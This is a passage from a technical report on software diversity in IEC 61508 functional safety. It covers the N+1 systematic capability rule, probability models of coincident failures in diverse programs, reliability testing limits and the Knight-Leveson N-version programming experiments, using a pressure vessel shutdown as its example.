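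Annex A of Part 3 is the best source for the exact grade of each entry, because the guides merge entries that IEC grades separately. The 61508 Association lists "diverse programming" as a requirement at SIL 4 without distinguishing programs that share a specification from programs that do not. It includes a diverse monitor on the same computer among the techniques that are particularly valuable at SIL 3 and 4, and credits it with R2. *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, from the training firm Risknowlogy, suggests the same technique from SIL 2 upwards. The 61508 Association's guide is also inconsistent, listing computer-aided specification tools as highly recommended at SIL 3 in one place and only recommended in another.

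A diverse monitor is much smaller than a second full program. Risknowlogy's example is a pump that doses a chemical. The main program calculates the flow from demand and temperature, and the monitor checks only a few simple rules every 10 milliseconds:

- The flow must stay below a fixed maximum.
- It must not rise too quickly.
- The flow meter must show some flow when the program commands it.
- The message from the main program must arrive intact.

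The pump may run only if all the checks pass, and if the monitor stops, a watchdog timer switches the pump off. The monitor would not detect a dose that is wrong but within bounds, and it can also contain mistakes. In the published code, the third rule would stop the pump from ever starting, because the flow meter reads zero until the pump runs. That mistake is a safe one, but it shows that even a very short monitor needs testing.

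Comparing two versions can also provide evidence in earlier phases. At SIL 3, the 61508 Association accepts a complete comparison with a simulation as R2 evidence that a specification is correct, if the simulation covers enough cases and the developers can justify every discrepancy. To check a new compiler, developers can rebuild an old version of the program with it, run the same tests on both builds and compare the results.

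### The rule for combining two elements

Developing a program to SC 3 is expensive, and some existing components cannot meet the requirements at all. Part 2 lets designers combine two elements of lower capability instead. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity*, a consultancy's summary, quotes the rule from clause 7.4.3. Two elements of capability N may together count as N+1 if they are sufficiently independent and a systematic fault in one causes the safety function to fail only in combination with a systematic fault in the other. Microchip's *Rationale*, a chip manufacturer's explanation, adds that designers may use an element in this way only once, so they cannot reach SC 3 by pairing four SC 1 programs and then pairing the pairs.

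The vessel's shutdown is a SIL 3 function. Suppose the company has two shutdown programs, each of SC 2. The argument for using them together goes as follows:

1. Each team shows that its program meets the SC 2 requirements on its own.
2. The designers show that one systematic fault cannot defeat the function. If program A has a limit of 26 bar and program B has 2.6 bar, B still opens the valve at 2.6 bar, as long as either program can do so alone.
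3. They carry out a common cause failure analysis to show that the programs are sufficiently independent in their design and in the way the plant uses them.
4. They may then claim SC 3 for the pair.
5. They check everything outside the pair. A comparator that both outputs pass through can defeat the function with a single fault, so it needs SC 3 by itself. Two pressure transmitters of the same SC 2 model also remain SC 2, because both contain the same firmware.

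The second step rules out some arrangements that look equally redundant.

| Programs in the vessel's shutdown system | Capability of the combination |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one SC 2 program | SC 2 |
| Two independent SC 2 programs, either of which can order the shutdown (1oo2) | SC 3 |
| Two independent SC 2 programs that must both order it (2oo2) | SC 2 |
| Three independent SC 2 programs, any of which can order it (1oo3) | SC 3 |
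| Independent SC 2 and SC 1 programs, either of which can order it | SC 2 |

In the 2oo2 arrangement, a mistake in either program is enough to block the shutdown. The pair qualifies again if a comparator orders the shutdown whenever the programs differ. It does not qualify if the comparator only raises an alarm, because an operator would have only two seconds to react.

The last row differs from the hardware rule, under which a SIL 2 channel and a SIL 1 channel may together count as SIL 3. For systematic capability, both elements must have at least capability N. The SC 1 program limits N to 1, so the pair gets only SC 2, which the SC 2 program already has alone. A designer who applied the hardware rule to software would overstate the result by one level.

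The limits from the PFD and the safe failure fraction still apply, so the function can claim only the lowest of the three levels.

### What counts as proof of independence

Separate project teams are the easiest part to show, and they are not enough. Suppose both programs use the same library routine to convert the transmitter's current into a pressure. If the routine has a scaling error and returns half the true pressure, both programs will wait until the vessel reaches 5.2 bar, even though neither team made a mistake in its own code. An assessor would therefore look for shared parts at every stage. Drawing on the 61508 Association and Risknowlogy, the evidence for the vessel would include:

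- **Specifications:** who wrote each one, and where each got the limit of 2.6 bar.
- **Code and tools:** the languages, compilers and libraries for each program. A compiler is in IEC's most critical class of tools because it produces the code that runs, so one faulty compiler can damage both programs.
- **Resources on a shared computer:** separate memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, and a separate clock, with proof that one program cannot use up what the other needs.
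- **Communication:** messages that go only one way, with sequence numbers and checksums, and no shared variables.
- **Authority:** wiring or memory protection that stops the main program from overriding the second one's shutdown order.
- **The common cause analysis itself:** the credible ways in which one event could disable both programs, and the defence against each.

The 61508 Association's requirement for separate resources concerns safety and non-safety software on one device, but the same evidence applies to two safety programs. Most of this evidence is easy to inspect. For example, an assessor can read the compiler's name in the build record or check the wiring diagram. Specifications are harder to check because two documents by different authors may both rely on the same hazard study. If the study gave the wrong pressure for the vessel, both specifications would repeat the error.

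### The third edition

The third edition will put more weight on this analysis. The draft of Part 2 adds requirements on common cause failures, with an annex on what starts them and how they spread through an architecture. It also adds requirements on diagnostic functions and moves the material on semiconductors into a separate document. The draft of Part 3 includes an annex of requirements on confidence in software tools.

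IEC's published list of changes to Part 1 includes a clearer separation between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element has achieved. Under the current edition, manufacturers and buyers easily confuse the two when they speak of a "SIL 3 program". The list also includes more detailed competence requirements and new requirements on levels of independence for people who carry out assurance activities. The scope mentions artificial intelligence, human factors and security, with few requirements attached.

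The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. Two days later the catalogue still listed the new edition as in development and the 2010 edition as published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date. The published summaries do not mention a change to the N+1 rule, but a stricter common cause analysis would make credit under the rule harder to claim.

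### Whether one level is the right credit

One objection to the extra level is that nobody derived it from measurements. Ladkin also doubts the starting grades, and if SC 2 has no measured meaning, then one level above it has none either. He reports a consensus among experts that following the tables in Annex A has no demonstrable correlation with software quality. He accepts that good methods may make a difference, and writes that the British company Praxis HIS achieved error rates up to 100 times lower than the usual one to three errors per thousand lines of safety-critical code. But its methods came with a particular company culture and a stable staff, and he knew of no reliable figures for highly dependable software that depend on methods alone.

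Engineers have also questioned the form of the rule. Ricque (2013), in *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, reduced the process industry standard's version to a formula: if elements A and B each have capability N and together tolerate one fault, their combination has capability N+1. The formula mixes fault tolerance, which is a property of the architecture, with systematic capability, which describes how people developed each element. It also has no term for independence, without which a second program adds no protection.

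The rule can be defended as a cautious convention, and a rough calculation partly supports that defence. The calculation assumes that a program of SC N fails on at most 10⁻ᴺ of demands, the upper limit for SIL N, although IEC 61508 does not equate SC with a failure probability.

| Each program | Limit for one program | Limit for two, if they fail independently | Limit that the rule credits |
|---|---|---|---|
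| SC 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| SC 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| SC 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |

In every row the standard credits the second program with a factor of ten. This in effect assumes that when one program fails, the other fails on the same demand at most one time in ten. It resembles a beta factor of 10%, the most pessimistic value in the machinery checklist. For two SC 3 programs, the credit is 100 times smaller than independence would justify. The ban on repeating the step also stops designers from gaining more credit by adding cheap programs. But for two SC 1 programs the rule leaves no margin, because it gives them the full credit that independence would justify.

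The assumption of one in ten is also doubtful where the two programs share a specification. Specification was the primary cause of 44% of the incidents that the Health and Safety Executive studied. If, as a rough guide, the same share of an SC 2 program's failures came from a specification that both teams used, the pair would fail on at least 4.4 × 10⁻³ of demands. That is in the SIL 2 range, although the designer would be claiming SC 3. The teams' own mistakes, whether independent or not, would add to this, and the experiments on independently written programs bear on how many there are.

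A credit of one level is therefore defensible when the two programs have separately derived requirements and the common cause analysis is thorough. The case for it is weaker when both programs come from a single specification. For the vessel, having a second engineer derive the pressure limit from the design data would probably reduce the risk more than having a second team code the same 2.6 bar limit in another language.

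## Probability models of two diverse programs

Even if two engineers derive the vessel's pressure limit separately, the teams that write the two programs will make their own mistakes. The credit for a second program depends on how often those mistakes make both programs fail on the same demand. A simple probability model explains why two teams can work in complete isolation and still produce programs that fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

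### Easy and difficult demands

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treats writing a program as a random draw from all the shutdown programs that competent teams might write for the vessel. A demand here means the whole course of an event, such as a pressure that climbs from 2.0 to 2.6 bar in half a minute while one transmitter gives noisy readings. The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the share of the possible programs that would fail on demand x, which is also the chance that a team picked at random writes a program that fails on x.

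The average of θ over the demands that the plant produces, written E θ, is the PFD to expect of one program. If two teams work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular demand x is θ(x) × θ(x). Nobody knows which demand will come next, so the PFD to expect of a 1oo2 pair is the average of θ² over all demands:

PFD (1oo2) = E(θ²) = (E θ)² + Var θ.

The first term is the result for programs that fail independently. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from one demand to another. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally difficult.

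Suppose that 1% of the vessel's demands have θ = 0.1, perhaps because the pressure surges during a power dip, and the other 99% have θ = 0.0001. The PFD of one program is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³. If two programs failed independently, the PFD of the pair would be the square of this, 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Under the model, it is 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001², or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is 83 times higher. Nearly all of the pair's PFD comes from the 1% of demands that are hard. If program A has just failed, there is a 91% chance that the demand was one of these. The chance that B fails too is therefore about 9%, compared with 0.1% on a random demand.

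Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The coins don't influence each other, but they share the condition, as two programs share the demand.

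Programs can fail together more often than independence predicts even when average difficulty is low, because the excess depends only on how much difficulty varies between inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, the rest each cause between 1% and 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure probability of one program is 2 × 10⁻⁴. A 1oo2 pair then has a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, about 145 times the figure under independence. Eckhardt and Lee also studied majority voting among larger numbers of programs. Five such programs would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ if they failed independently, but 17 are needed under their model. They had no measurements of θ, so these figures show only the size of the effect under plausible assumptions.

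Majority voting can also be less reliable than using a single program. If 60% of programs fail on a demand, a single program has a 60% chance of failing and a 2oo3 vote has a 65% chance, because the majority is usually wrong. A 1oo2 pair is never worse than one of its programs, since θ² is never larger than θ.

The model also gives a condition under which the one-in-ten assumption behind IEC 61508's N+1 rule holds. The chance that the second program fails when the first has failed is E(θ²) / E θ, which cannot exceed 0.1 if no demand would cause more than a tenth of all programs to fail. The vessel example just meets this condition. An error in a shared specification violates it, because every program fails on the affected demands (θ = 1). If the specification is wrong for one demand in 10,000, the pair's PFD is at least 10⁻⁴, however well the teams work.

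### The average pair and the actual pair

A plant owner buys one pair of programs, which may be much better or worse than the average pair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, imagine a function with five possible demands and four programs that a team might write. None of the four fails on the most common demand, which makes up 99% of all demands.

| Program | Chance that a team writes it | Share of demands on which it fails |
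|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.55% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.85% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.85% |
| 4 | 30% | 0.05% |

Programs 2 and 3 fail on the same two demands, and program 1 fails on one of these and on another rare one. Program 4 fails only on a demand that the others handle. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.58% for one program and 0.37% for a pair. If failures were independent, the average for a pair would be 0.0034%. The PFD varies widely from pair to pair.

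| What the two teams write | Chance | Share of demands on which both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Program 4 and one of the others | 42% | none |
| Program 4 twice | 9% | 0.05% |
| Program 1, and program 2 or 3 | 12% | 0.45% |
| Program 1 twice | 1% | 0.55% |
| Programs 2 and 3 in any combination | 36% | 0.85% |

In more than a third of cases, the second program does not improve reliability. In 42% of cases, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Nobody can tell from the development process alone which outcome a project has produced.

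A second program can still help protect against an unusually bad first one. In another hypothetical case, Littlewood and colleagues suppose that adding a second program only halves the average PFD, from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, but lowers the PFD that an assessor can claim with 99% confidence from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. This would happen if good programs tended to share a few faults, while the extra faults in poor programs affected different demands.

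Measuring θ for a real function would require many independently written programs, and an industrial project has two at most. Testing each program separately on different classes of demand gives partial information. Suppose each of the vessel's programs has a PFD of 10⁻³ and all the failures occur during start-up, which accounts for 5% of demands. Each program then fails on 2% of start-up demands. Even if the two failed independently within that class, they would fail together on 0.05 × 0.02² = 2 × 10⁻⁵ of all demands, 20 times the figure from multiplying their overall PFDs. Littlewood and colleagues propose the sum of these products over all classes as a *claim limit*, the lowest PFD a regulator would accept as a claim for the pair, because the programs probably fail together more often than independence predicts within each class as well.

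Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) reviewed research and standards in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, a report for Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, and found no standard way to assess how much protection a particular kind of diversity gives. They also note that, under the aviation software standard DO-178C, the degree of difference between two versions is not usually measurable, so developers generally treat diversity as extra protection on top of the standard's other activities.

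### Making the programs differ on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both teams draw from the same population of programs. A project manager can instead require the teams to use different programming languages, design methods or tests, which engineers call *forced diversity*. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, θA and θB. The PFD to expect of a pair with one program from each method is

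PFD (1oo2) = E θA × E θB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard under method A also tend to be hard under method B. It is negative if demands that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the two methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals the variance in the earlier formula.

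Suppose method A produces programs that handle slow leaks well and sudden surges badly, and method B does the reverse. Each has θ = 0.1 on its own hard demands, which make up 1% of the total, and θ = 0.0001 on the rest. Either program alone has a PFD of 1.1 × 10⁻³, as before.

| Pair of programs | PFD (1oo2) |
|---|---|
| Both from method A | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One from each method, with a tenth of the hard demands in common | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
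| Independent failures | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One from each method, with no hard demands in common | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Forced diversity is therefore worth pursuing even when the covariance stays positive, since the pair in the second row is ten times better than two programs from one method. Doing better than independence is much harder. In this example, the covariance becomes positive once the two methods share more than about one in a hundred of their hard demands, and no designer could show that the overlap in a real system is smaller than that. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

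For any pair of methods, the mixed pair's PFD is at most the average of the PFDs of an AA pair and a BB pair. This is because (θA − θB)² is never negative, so θA × θB is at most the average of θA² and θB². But a mixed pair can be worse than the better of those two pairs. Suppose method B produces programs that fail on half of all slow leaks and on 15% of surges. Although A and B have very different weak points, the mixed pair's PFD is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, 50% higher than that of two programs from method A. A manager would need to know both difficulty functions to choose well, but engineers seldom know more than which mistakes a method tends to prevent. Littlewood and colleagues report that in a 2oo3 vote, mixing methods of equal average quality can even give a worse result than using one method throughout.

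These limits also apply when one channel trips on pressure and the other on temperature. Using different sensors helps protect against a common physical failure, but the developers of both programs may still find the same situations difficult. The assessor needs positive evidence before claiming that design faults in the two programs rarely coincide.

The models describe programs at a fixed moment, but developers keep testing and correcting their programs. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood extended the difficulty model to include this process. Debugging makes each program more reliable, but it may also make the two programs less diverse, so the reliability of the pair can improve less than that of each program.

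### What testing can establish

If nobody can assume a value for the covariance, an alternative is to test the pair directly and count the demands on which both programs fail. Showing with 99% confidence that the pair's PFD is no higher than p takes about 4.6 / p demands without both programs failing on the same demand. The same arithmetic applies to hours of continuous running.

| PFD to demonstrate | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence | Time at one simulated demand a minute |
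|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 1 month |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 9 years |

These figures apply to a single program or to a pair that engineers test as one unit. Engineers completed such a test on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The test needs realistic demands and a way to judge every response correctly. If one failure occurs in 6,600 demands, the result still gives 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³. But engineers will want to correct the fault, and they must then restart the count.

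Extrapolating from the steady improvement during debugging also does little to help. Large faults show up early, and those that remain are hard to find and each add little to the failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the discovered faults were so small that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that reliability growth models cannot remove the need for excessive testing.

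Butler and Finelli conclude that assuming two diverse programs fail independently does not reduce the testing needed. Two programs with a PFD of 10⁻³ each would form a pair with a PFD of 10⁻⁶ if they failed independently. To check that assumption, engineers would have to show that joint failures are that rare, which takes 4.6 million demands. That test would establish the pair's PFD by itself. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they add that no subjective argument is strong enough to justify treating independence as an axiom.

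These critics were concerned with reliability requirements far stricter than the vessel's. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or per cycle, prompted their original paper. For 99% confidence in 10⁻⁹ per hour, a program would have to run for 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years, without a failure. In the original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that such requirements are often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They claim only that nobody can demonstrate in advance that software is this good, not that such software cannot exist.

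Testing is much more practical for protective functions with rare demands, since even the upper limit for SIL 4 takes only 46,000 demands to demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but acknowledges in Part 7 that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The models above also work best for rare demands, because demands months apart can reasonably be treated as independent. A continuous controller reads its sensors many times a second, and an error may persist in its memory from one reading to the next. Littlewood and colleagues therefore recommend treating a whole flight or production run as one demand, since attempts to model each reading separately have brought no appreciable benefit.

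### A simple channel that may have no faults

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) avoids the covariance by making the two channels unequal. Channel A is a full shutdown program, complex enough that it must contain faults. Channel B does very little, perhaps opening the valve at a fixed pressure, and is simple enough that its developers may have made it perfect, meaning that it will never fail because of a design fault, however long it runs. The idea came from Sizewell B, where a program of about 100,000 lines works alongside a much simpler hard-wired system, and either can shut the reactor down.

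Let pA be A's PFD and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The pB in question is the share of imperfect programs among all those that comparable teams would produce for the same simple task. It says nothing about how often an imperfect B fails. The argument then has four steps:

1. The pair can fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. The PFD of the pair is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
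3. B's perfection is a fixed property of the whole program and does not depend on which demand arrives. If pA and pB are known, A's failure on a demand therefore reveals nothing about whether B is perfect.
4. The two events are therefore independent, and the PFD of the pair is at most pA × pB.

With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Establishing this by testing the pair directly would take 460,000 demands. Testing A takes only 4,600, and the evidence for B comes mainly from proof and inspection.

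The third step fails for two ordinary programs because A's failure suggests a difficult demand, on which B is also more likely to fail. The step works here because the assessor assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, even if B would fail only once in a million demands. The argument does not depend on how engineers built channel A, so it could also apply to a simple checker beside a learned controller, provided that A's PFD is known.

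### Doubts about both channels

In practice, nobody knows pA or pB, so an assessor has only beliefs about them. The product of the two best estimates is correct only if those beliefs are independent. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the company was careless. A careless company would produce pA = 0.009 and pB = 0.09, and a careful one pA = 0.0001 and pB = 0.001. The averages are almost exactly 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and their product is 10⁻⁵. But the average of pA × pB is 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, eight times higher, because the high values of pA and pB occur together.

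Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only plausible link between the two doubts is a fault common to both channels, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements. They put all such doubts into a third number, C, the probability that a common fault exists, and assume that the pair then fails on every demand. The PFD of the pair is at most

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates when there is no common fault. They consider 10⁻⁵ reasonable for C, which matches a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes. With 10⁻³ for both PA and PB, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from C.

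For the vessel, with PB = 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the 4 × 10⁻⁵ left in the target after hardware failures. If the assessor insisted on C = 10⁻⁴, also a common limit in Britain, the design would miss its target however good the two programs were.

The estimate for B deserves the most scrutiny. Littlewood and Rushby put the probability that B is imperfect at 10⁻³. They attribute most of this to two causes: a mathematical specification that does not express what the engineers meant, and gaps between the model that they proved correct and the code that runs. They allow about 10⁻⁴ for a fault in the proof software. These are expert judgements, and the paper also reports a finding that calls for caution. Researchers who used software to analyse existing specifications in the formal language Z, including some of industrial importance, found flaws in most of them. Specifications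 that pass such an analysis should be better, but 10⁻² for B seems easier to defend than 10⁻³. A single failure of B in testing would also show that it is not perfect.

Ladkin, in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, recommends the method as a practical alternative to IEC's statistical guidance on "proven in use" software. He considers that guidance nearly useless because it requires exactly the same version and the same pattern of inputs, and a small change in inputs can cause a large change in what a program does. He also likes that any engineer can do the final calculation. He answers "likely no" to whether the assessor's doubts about the two channels are independent, and adds shared mechanisms, such as the communication between the channels and the surrounding system, to the possible common causes. He accepts C as the remedy. His illustration states the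 nuclear limit per operating hour but adds it to probabilities per demand, so the calculation is valid only if C is also a probability per demand.

C may not capture every link between the doubts. The careless company in the example above might have understood every requirement but tested A poorly and checked B's proof poorly. The assessor would then have overestimated both channels for the same reason. An assessor could increase C to allow for this, but would have little basis for choosing the amount.

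A more cautious approach assumes nothing about how the doubts about the two channels are related. Suppose the assessor is 99.9% confident that pA is at most 10⁻³, and 99.9% confident that pB is at most 10⁻². In the worst case, there is a 0.1% chance that both bounds are wrong together and both channels fail on every demand. The PFD of the pair could be as high as 0.001 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁵, or about 10⁻³, which is 100 times the product of the two bounds. To keep the worst case near 10⁻⁵, the assessor would need about 99.999% confidence in each bound.

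Channel B also introduces spurious trips. Littlewood and Rushby estimate their rate by multiplying the probability that B is imperfect in this respect by the rate at which an imperfect B would trip spuriously. If that probability is 10⁻² and an imperfect B would stop the vessel unnecessarily once a year, the expected rate is one extra shutdown in 100 years, which is a small drawback given the protection B provides.

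Later work by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) starts with a probability that B is perfect and uses Bayes' rule to raise it as B runs without failing. The result depends on how often B would fail if it did contain a fault, which the assessor doesn't know. Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that B is perfect and B then passes 4,600 realistic demands. If a faulty B would fail on average once in 1,000 demands, that confidence rises to about 99.9%, but if it would fail only once in 10,000, the confidence rises to about 93%.

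| B's PFD if it is imperfect | Probability that B is perfect after the test | Chance that B fails on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 96% | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 90.04% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the fault would show up only once in a million demands, the test hardly changes the probability of perfection, but such a fault matters little. The middle row is the worst case, so whatever the size of the fault, the chance that B fails on the next demand is at most 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. Without the initial belief, the same 4,600 demands would support only a bound of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence.

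The improvement therefore comes from the 90%, which the test cannot provide. An assessor has to base that figure on the proof, the simplicity of the design, or the record of earlier products from the same process. If the starting figure were 50%, the worst case would be seven times higher. Some of the bounds in Zhao's thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, are very conservative, and the thesis proposes ways to relax them. It also suggests that they could warn engineers and regulators about claims based on less rigorous reasoning.

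## Experiments on independently written programs

The probability models do not specify how much the difficulty of demands varies for real programmers. To find out, researchers had many people write the same program, ran every version on the same inputs, and counted the inputs on which several versions failed. They were mostly interested in *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write N versions of a program, the versions run in parallel, and a voter selects the majority output.

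### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment, reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), used a simplified anti-missile task from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, representing radar echoes, and decides whether to unlock the launch button of an interceptor. It first evaluates fifteen conditions, including whether any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit in a circle of a given radius and whether any three form a triangle larger than a given area. It then combines the conditions using a table supplied with the input. Each input produces 241 true-or-false results, but only the last one, the launch decision, would matter in use.

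Twenty-seven students each wrote a version in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. Most had only a few months of work experience. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to fix ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment on the same task. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions only by email.

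Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random test cases, which were different for each program because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The accepted versions then ran on one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Knight and Leveson estimate that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of use, if the radar detects something unusual every ten minutes.

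### How often the versions failed together

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst version failed on 9,656 inputs. The average version failed on 702, a failure rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇:

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no version fails) − P(exactly one fails).

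According to a recalculation in the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026), independent versions would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, which is 100.5 standard deviations higher. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
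|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

For two channels, an input on which k versions fail contains k(k − 1)/2 failing pairs, so the table contains 4,550 joint failures, spread over 351 possible pairs. The average pair fails together on 13 inputs in a million, compared with 0.36 if failures were independent. That is 36 times the rate expected under independence, but 54 times lower than the average failure rate of a single version. When one version fails, the other also fails 1.8% of the time, which is well below the one in ten that the N+1 rule in IEC 61508 implies.

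Pairs varied widely around the average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them, so adding version 20 as a second channel to version 8 would gain nothing. But of the 90 pairs that combined a faulty version from each university, 54 never failed together. Nobody could have told the good pairs from the bad ones by looking at how the students worked, since the students who wrote versions 8 and 20 were at opposite ends of the country.

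### The shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The unshared faults they describe were slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures. Another programmer wrote the index i instead of j, which caused 1,297. A fault that affects 1,297 inputs in a million has a 77% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests, so it isn't surprising that such slips survived the acceptance test.

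The shared mistakes were subtler, and Knight and Leveson attribute them to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the specification. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This would be correct with exact arithmetic, but the task required comparisons to six significant digits. Angles of 0.0002 and 0.0005 radians are different, but both cosines round to 1.00000. More than one programmer also remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

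Programs that share a mistake may still rarely fail on the same input. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it caused two or more of them to fail on the same input only eight times.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) re-examined the faults and found that some programmers had made logically equivalent errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. It also found versions that failed on the same inputs because of apparently different errors. Some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. For a pressure vessel, such an input might be a transmitter that restarts during a pressure surge. One program might mishandle the missing readings and another the sudden jump when they return, and both would fail on the same demand.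 An assessor who compares two programs line by line and finds no common fault has therefore not shown that they fail on different demands.

### The dispute over the method

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Nearly five years after their first paper, Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The table summarises the main objections, as Knight and Leveson quote them, and their answers.

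| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| The students followed no prescribed development method, so their programs were of low quality. | The students chose their own methods, and their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that published failure rates. |
| Two hundred test cases are far too few for critical software. | The 200 cases only decided which programs entered the experiment. The students had already tested their own programs. |
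| A six-page specification left little room for diversity. | UCLA's specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms, which leaves less room for diversity. |
| Among 82 faults that UCLA removed from six programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical. | UCLA did not test for independence, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. |
| A voting system produces a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors. | A system that produces no result when users need one has also failed. |

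Knight and Leveson are more convincing on the first four points. The last depends on whether the equipment has a safe state. An aircraft in flight has none, so three versions giving three different wrong answers amount to a failure. The vessel does have one, so the system can open the valve whenever the two channels disagree, even if both are wrong. Knight and Leveson counted every input on which two versions were wrong, including those on which the versions' 241 results were wrong in different ways. Their figures therefore overstate how often a comparator that checked all the results would miss an error.

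The argument about process can be tested by repeating the experiment with a more disciplined process. In a NASA-sponsored experiment of this kind, sixty programmers from four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program, using a method close to UCLA's. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published the analysis in 1991. According to Knight and Leveson, the group concluded, as they had, that the versions did not fail independently. Their reply also compares the results of the main experiments up to that time.

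| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 1978 | 7 | 32 | not reported | 0.10 |
| Kelly, 1983 | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knight and Leveson, 1986 | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| UCLA, 1987 | 6 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

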